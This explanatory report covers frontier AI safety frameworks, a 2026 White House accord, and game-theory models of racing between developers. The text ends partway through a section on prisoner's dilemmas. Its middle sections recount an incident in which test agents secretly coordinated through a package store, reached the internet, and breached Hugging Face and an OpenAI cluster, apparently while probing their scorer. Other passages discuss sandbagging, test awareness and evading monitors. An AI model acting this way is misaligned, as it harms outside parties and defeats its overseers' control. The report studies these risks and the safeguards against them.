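# Safety-first AI development and international commitments to reduce AI risk

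## What safety-first development means and who is involved

Safety-first AI development means building advanced AI in a way that can change in response to evidence of danger. It concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability so far, and developers, the companies that train them. A safety-first developer uses this evidence to decide whether to train a model at all, use it inside the company, release it, restrict who may use it, or withdraw it after release. Holding back at any of these points loses the developer time or money, and a competitor that does not hold back may gain. Companies and governments have therefore tried to bind one another through joint pledges, declarations, diplomatic channels and laws.

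A developer can employ hundreds of people to study how models reason, or how to improve their alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend), and still release every model on schedule. This research makes the developer safety-first only if some possible finding would have changed a release date. Several developers write down such findings in advance as capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Outsiders can judge such a promise more easily when it was made before the test result.

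Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people keep control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He supports pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He concedes that a careful company has more influence on the others when it leads the field, but that its lead also speeds the field up. He claims that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, though as head of the company he has an interest in that conclusion.

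### The main risks

A model that can find flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. This makes cyberattacks the most immediate kind of misuse, and they are hard to block without also blocking legitimate requests, because the two often look alike. Developers use filters called classifiers to catch high-risk requests to their released models. They switch these filters off in some internal tests because they need to know what the model can do without them to choose adequate safeguards.

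Misuse in biology means that someone uses a model to get the expert help they lacked to make or modify a dangerous pathogen. The concern is more about how much harm a single case could do than how often it might happen, because a pathogen can keep spreading after its release and nobody can recall it. Developers have to judge this risk mostly from tests and expert opinion, since waiting for better evidence would mean waiting for an attack.

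Loss of control occurs when a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they fail to notice, or cannot stop or correct it. It can happen without a malicious user. One way it can happen is through reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training or testing by a means its developers did not intend. About a decade ago, the standard example was a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting the same targets over and over without finishing the course. That behavior was harmless, but in July 2026 the same tendency led to a break-in at another company.

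### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in began while OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent (a model that acts by itself over many steps, using software tools) must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. But the agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network that was connected to the internet. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves came from those 198.

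On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task asked for help by creating folders in Artifactory whose names other agents could read. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages this way. By 13 July roughly 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the evaluation organisation METR. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments. Meanwhile, agents had exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. On 10 July one of them found 14 working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July agents combined these credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production server workers, obtain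 credentials to its internal systems and download four private code repositories. METR estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Some noted in their written reasoning that the target lay outside their task, but joined in anyway. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also gone to law enforcement, without knowing whose model was responsible. On 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI pointed to suspicious activity involving Artifactory credentials. By that day, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and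 OpenAI made its involvement public the next day.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some warning signs could have triggered an earlier response. According to its technical report, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline and closed the known holes, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling that response did not realize that the agents were communicating with one another.

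The two August accounts emphasize different reasons why the agents attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do. OpenAI says a primary reason was to search for solutions online. METR concluded that the attack seemed to aim mainly at finding out how the automated scorer worked. Most of the agents could already produce the correct flag by reverse-engineering it, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained it through the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores. OpenAI's account includes this too, and the two explanations fit together reasonably well.

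METR's figures deserve some caution. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 very long transcripts with the help of AI agents they call "often-unreliable". They also gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information from the text, though METR reports that no redaction affected its conclusions except where noted. The rough size of the event is not in doubt, since OpenAI's own reconstruction describes the same swarm and intrusion.

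A safety-first rule that governs only public releases would not have covered this incident, because the research model was never being considered for release. The decisions that mattered were whether to train the model further after the first odd behaviour, and under what conditions to run it internally. OpenAI afterwards quarantined the model's weights (the numbers that encode a trained model) and delayed some of its training. People regained control, so the case fell well short of the worst scenarios, but they regained it eleven days after the agents had rebuilt their message board. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, though the count gives little idea of how serious each one was.

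### How fast capabilities rose

According to the same records, on 8 May 2026 an agent in training tried to make Artifactory fetch material from the internet on its behalf, and failed. On 26 May other agents succeeded with the same type of attack. By 11 July agents were chaining together unknown flaws in another company's live systems. Some of this progress came from later agents building on notes that earlier ones had posted, so the nine weeks are not a clean measure of how quickly the underlying models improved. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had already produced, between them, at least one correct answer to 700 of the 898 tasks in the ExploitGym test, each of which requires a working attack on real software.

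Cybersecurity may be an unusually fast-moving field, and success there does not show that AI is equally strong in other fields. In November 2026, Amodei described a broader pattern of AI overtaking people "in domain after domain". OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open-source models that anyone can download, will soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents. If so, one company's restraint protects the world only from that company's models.

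### Who can promise restraint, and how firmly

Restraint can come from one company, from several together, or from states. A single company can act fastest because it needs nobody else's agreement. Anthropic acted alone in autumn 2026 when it committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. An agreement among several companies can ease each one's fear of falling behind the others, but not its fear of falling behind companies that don't join. States can compel companies within their borders, but they need the cooperation of other states to restrain companies elsewhere.

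The promises also differ in what happens when someone breaks them.

| Form | Who makes it | If someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | One or more companies, in public | No legal penalty attached to the promise; the cost is to reputation |
| Political declaration | Governments, in a joint text | No breach of law; the cost is diplomatic |
| Treaty | States, usually by signature and ratification | A breach of international law, though enforcement depends largely on the other states |
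| Law | A legislature, for those under its jurisdiction | Fines, court orders or other penalties |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence belongs in the row for voluntary commitments, despite the rank of its signatories. President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the signatories as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

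Five of the six signatories are the main American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. The sixth, Nvidia, is best known for the chips the others use to train their models. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. China also has strong developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, but none has signed the accord.

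Among governments, the United States and China matter most because they are the two main rivals in building AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, describes them as competing for dominance while also planning a channel for warning each other when an AI system causes a serious incident. Other governments have a stake whether or not frontier developers work in their countries. VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. The United Kingdom runs a government institute that tests advanced models, and the European Union has written obligations for developers into law. Independent organisations such as METR have no power to stop developers, and their influence depends on the access that developers grant them.

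### "Super intelligence" in American official usage

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as far as the law permits. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the full text. Under the order's third section, the new term for now covers exactly the technologies that an existing federal statute defines as artificial intelligence. That definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so it is broad enough to cover a spam filter. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

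Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at practically every mental task. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) therefore warned that the government's use of the term for AI in general would cause confusion. The date of a US document usually resolves the confusion. An executive order of June 2026, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence", and agencies need not revise such earlier texts. After 29 September, "super intelligence" in a US government statement normally means AI of any kind, including the systems already in use. The "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", Washington's name for its talks with Beijing, uses the term in this broad sense.

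## How a developer's safety rules decide what may be trained and released

Several developers have promised restraint in safety frameworks, published rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have produced a framework together. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such documents as a foundation for the AI laws of California, New York and the European Union.

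In rough outline, the developer names a danger, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for it. It then runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave, to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and decides whether to continue training the model, use it internally, or release it. The developer then publishes some of its reasoning.

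Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July, when version 3.4 took effect. OpenAI began rewriting its own policy in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI still used the thresholds in version 2, from April 2025, when it assessed its model GPT-6 Astra over the following weeks.

### Dangers and thresholds

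OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three capability areas, including cybersecurity and making biological and chemical weapons. A separate list of research categories covers dangers that OpenAI does not yet understand or cannot yet measure well, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. These include autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a task. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and handles it through usage rules and misuse investigations.

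OpenAI sets two capability levels in each of the three areas. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" as ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" as ability that could open unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

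Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should be able to show.

| Danger | A model reaches the threshold when | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | it significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain one and use it | Classifiers, special access for trusted users, bug bounties, security controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
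| Novel chemical or biological weapons | it can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same protections over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers on early detection | The same argument, extended to well-funded attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | people rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage with irreversible effects | Regular reports on abilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the model will not commit such sabotage |
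| Automated research | it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation | Ambitious security projects, logging of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests, outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, company insiders and the model's own goals |

The table has no separate threshold for cybersecurity, so cyber ability like Astra's would not by itself trigger anything in it. Anthropic notes that it addresses some other risks outside the policy, for example through its usage rules.

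The threshold for novel weapons shows how much detail a definition needs before anyone can apply it. It specifies a weapon that could cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19, and a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With only the best AI models of 2023, that team would have to recruit experts who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. Without that fixed baseline, a developer could argue that each new model adds little to the last one, and no model would ever cross the threshold.

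Anthropic promises to carry out its own plans, but not to meet the industry-wide recommendations alone. It fears that if one careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to pausing when it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then delay until its precautions match theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little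 about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies.

### OpenAI's cyber decisions, from High to Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. Version 2 of its safety framework requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development as well, including training.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, then unreleased. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. On 18 August, it described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

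OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding, but it acted before then. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites both the early evidence on Astra and the Hugging Face incident as separate reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. A precautionary rule ought to work this way, because a developer that waited for certainty would run its most dangerous tests under its old safeguards.

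OpenAI still released Astra to customers within days of the finding. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the more widely available version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI thus responded to the highest level in its framework by restricting who could use certain abilities.

Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 5.5 had milder consequences. The company judged that the model had reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. CB-1 commits Anthropic to maintaining protections it already applies. Under Anthropic's own plans, even CB-2 would mostly have extended these protections to more kinds of use. The industry-wide recommendations become stricter by a larger margin between the two thresholds. At CB-2, they call for security roughly at SL4, a level defined by the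 research organisation RAND, which would probably prevent even well-funded attackers from stealing or modifying the model's weights.

### Safeguards

Safeguards against misuse work in layers because each one lets something through. An October 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists four layers. The company checks who a customer is before relaxing any restriction. Classifiers scan requests and answers in real time and can stop an answer while the model is still producing it. Other classifiers check the material more thoroughly afterward. A model that needs little compute scans everything and passes suspicious cases to a stronger one. A response team deals with new jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. The current policy requires classifiers at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic used at this level of protection.

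Someone who steals the model weights can run the model without any of these layers. Frameworks therefore combine limits on use with security against theft, and Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations also cover theft by insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO".

The Hugging Face incident exposed a different gap, since the agents involved were being tested and had no outside customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes what the company changed. OpenAI now holds that frontier models should be trained without live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes inside virtual machines and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out or contact agents they should be unable to reach. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. According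 to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, which gives some idea of how much computing a competitor saves by not doing it.

### Who holds each decision

At Anthropic, internal specialists assess the risk and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

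They must approve the report themselves only when the decision to go ahead rests largely on a marginal risk analysis, Anthropic's term for the argument that its models add relatively little to the risk other companies' models already pose. A developer in a race will find that argument attractive, so requiring more approvals for it makes sense. The chief executive and the scaling officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. The same two people can therefore judge a model against a threshold and propose changing that threshold.

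Anthropic's employees provide some check. At least 200 of them must receive the unredacted report. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and complaints about the scaling officer go to a board member. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right.

Under version 2, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards suffice and makes a recommendation. Management makes the final decision, as The Decoder explains. In November 2026, OpenAI added that a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation may oversee such decisions. It also wrote that the advisory group "may" review them, so it is unclear which cases the group must review.

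### Training and internal use

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework applied to development only at the Critical level. The company's November account describes three stages: research in sandboxes, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, when the company knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. As a model gains access to more systems, the company has to rely more on the model itself behaving well.

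Anthropic's policy sets the timing of its Risk Reports by date and by deployment. The reports cover every released model. They cover an internal model only if the company decides that it poses risks of misalignment or automated research significantly above those in an earlier report. Models that do large-scale research with full autonomy always meet this test. If Anthropic reaches this decision between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and it may already be using the model during that time. However, the August 2026 report describes a review before internal deployment, so Anthropic's practice goes somewhat beyond this timetable.

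Anthropic keeps a separate "frontier compliance framework" for its legal duties. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that this document is weaker and that nothing in it binds Anthropic on internal deployments, thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei now wants legislation to close this gap for all companies. His proposal would require them to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they start training a frontier model or deploy it internally, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

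### Vague thresholds

The automated-research threshold has caused the most trouble. Anthropic considers it reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it reached if AI progress has doubled in speed, or is expected to, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a developer in an ordinary year uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 9. At double the speed, two such years of progress fit into one, multiplying the effective scale by 9 × 9 = 81. Progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without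 such help. The trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that the threshold refers to the speed of progress in AI capabilities, since doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress ran out at the same time and the overall pace stayed constant. Its reason was that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The reasoning is coherent, but it means that AI could take over much of a company's research without meeting the threshold.

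The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which read the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the report's figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. The gap between 1.97 and 2 can hardly settle the question, because people disagree about how to measure the acceleration.

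On 10 November Anthropic declared in a filing to the American securities regulator, ahead of its planned share listing, that the threshold had been met. It based the finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two findings are compatible because the policy allows for expected as well as observed acceleration. Zinner defends the use of forecasts, arguing that by the time benchmarks show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already over. But the filing does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration, so outsiders cannot check the forecast. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

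The practical effect is unclear too. The policy requires outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique of version 2, makes a similar complaint. It objects that OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards are adequate, and says this makes the document not much of a commitment. It also points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical ability. By August 2026, OpenAI had to do so for a real model while it was still rewriting the rules.

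Anthropic defends its approach by arguing that precise rules become outdated. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, because its most accurate tests kept changing and fixed ones could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. It has since dropped fixed lists of required controls for future models and now asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is acceptable. It concedes that two developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a strong argument.

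### What tests can show

A model's failure to build a working attack in a test is much weaker evidence about its abilities than a success would be, because the testers may have prompted it badly. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought these omissions probably had only a small effect.

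The problem grows as models approach a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still wrote a report on the model's potential for sabotage, treating the model as though it might have crossed the threshold. OpenAI's precautionary treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex follows the same logic. Companies that take this approach will sometimes restrict a harmless model, and customers who could have used it for defence will lose out, but this seems justified when the danger is irreversible.

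A model that recognises a test might behave well only while its developers are watching, or hide an ability it has. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that its models may be better at covert action than they appear. The agents behind the Hugging Face break-in were thinking about how they would be scored.

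Developers respond by adding evidence from outside the tests. Anthropic plans to use interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, in its alignment assessments. OpenAI monitors what models do in use and measures how readily a monitor can detect misbehaviour from their written reasoning and actions. A monitor can easily catch a model that writes down its intention to cheat, but the more worrying kind of model, which leaves that intention out, is harder to catch. Containment works whether or not the model is pretending, provided the sandbox is sound.

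### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that a developer should have to present a safety case before a frontier training run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Training would stop unless the developer could argue convincingly that it was safe, whereas a plain threshold rule lets training continue unless a test finds danger. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases in its own work and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It acknowledges that these demands slow its releases.

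The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August report makes such an argument in eight claims. Anthropic argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that harm from their known faults should be low, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. The argument depends mostly on the claim that such misalignment is absent, because the company thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists.

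Four lines of evidence support that claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how these models were trained, and tests of the finished models. Anthropic judges that each line alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". This is reasonable if the four can fail independently. But if a model could behave well under every kind of examination, several might fail together, and the combined estimate would be too optimistic. Because Anthropic sets out its argument, readers can see where it might fail, which a list of test scores would not let them do.

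### Companies as their own judges

At both companies, the person who decides whether the argument is good enough works for the developer. Anthropic's August report includes a review of the misalignment assessment by Claude, the family of models being assessed. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally determine which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate, and it invited METR to examine the automated-research section with access to internal data and staff.

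That review went further than a company's own verdict would have, because it disputed the claim that the threshold had not been crossed. METR also thought that the public version of the report understated the acceleration. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's text, and it kept out material including the forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, conceded that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his justification that the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to speed up. The second reason is serious, but withholding the details means that the public has to take the most important numbers on trust just when they begin to matter.

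## Why competition can push safety down: the formal models

Both situations in which Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model depend on how far its competitors have got. A company can care about safety and still take risks it would rather avoid, because it expects others to take them. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when this happens. The models can show whether the pressure to take risks rises or falls when one condition changes, such as the number of rivals, but they reduce a developer to a handful of numbers, so they cannot forecast what a real company will do.

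### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

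The size of µ determines how much cutting corners helps a team. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If µ is 10, ability still mostly decides the contest, but if µ is 0.5, that point outweighs any possible difference in ability.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

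Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, both at a safety level of 0.8. If one of them goes down to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e = 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 less likely to work, which costs it 0.005. The cut pays. The other team can make the same calculation, and both keep cutting until the gain equals the cost. For n teams, this happens at

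s = µ / (en), or at s = 1 if µ is at least en.

In the example, safety settles at 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither team is more likely to win than if both had stayed at full safety, and each team's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

The result changes if the teams know more. When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. Averaging over all possible capabilities with the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

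| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model, lower enmity and a larger µ both reduce the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

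In this model, development is safest when teams are ignorant, which counts against calls for developers to be more open with one another. But the teams can use what they learn only to decide how much safety to give up. They cannot make an agreement or respond later to a rival who breaks it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. They also suggest merging teams and favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

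In a newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety instead of choosing a safety level. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

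Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but when there are fewer firms than that critical number, they also make it safer, because the firms put more into safety. A limit on computing power could therefore help when many firms are racing but reduce safety when few are.

The model also gives some support to acting alone. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. But a convincing commitment is hard to make. Anthropic's policy probably falls short of the binding commitment the model requires, because the company can amend it.

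### Why safer technology can lead to more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models two states racing to use a dangerous new technology. Each state learns more about the technology over time. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that both states would suffer. This is the safety-performance trade-off. A state that waits long enough will master the technology and can then use it without risk, but its rival may have won by then.

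One would expect research that makes the powerful version safer to reduce the danger. It has that effect if the states go on behaving as before, but it also makes the powerful version more tempting. In one of the draft's numerical examples, one state is ahead, enmity is 0.3, and deploying a version one step below a state's limit carries a 5% risk of disaster. The states' behaviour then depends on the risk of deploying at the limit:

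- Above about 20%, both states wait. If the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version straight away, and both states would deploy the powerful one if they drew level.
- Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they can.

Suppose research lowers this risk from 21% to 16%. Two states that have drawn level then switch from deploying a version with a 5% risk to deploying one with a 16% risk. The danger of each use more than triples even though the technology has become safer. Economists call this risk compensation. Once both states are deploying at their limit, further improvements do lower the total risk, because neither state can switch to a riskier version.

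The effect of better safety depends on how hostile the rivals are. Bitter rivals may already be using the riskiest version, so better safety helps them sooner. Moderately hostile rivals are showing more restraint, which better safety can lead them to abandon. Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that safety research is harmful. They suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a partial improvement until it is large enough to lower the overall risk, or first work on making a less powerful version safe.

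The other main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* concerns the state that is behind. In the 2013 model with public information, a close race is always more dangerous than a lopsided one, because the leader has no lead to give up for safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this holds only if the rivals are moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. A capable laggard facing a bitter rival will gamble on the technology it has, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. This might be a reason to help a laggard, or to give it something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact of the second kind that can be self-enforcing, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

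### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

Two companies that promise each other restraint may be playing either of two different games. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare the games using a payoff table, in which a company complies if it maintains an acceptable investment in safety and cheats otherwise. The numbers below are invented, and each is the payoff to the company making the choice.

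| Game | Own choice | If the rival complies | If the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Comply | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cheat | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | Comply | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Cheat | 2 | 1 |

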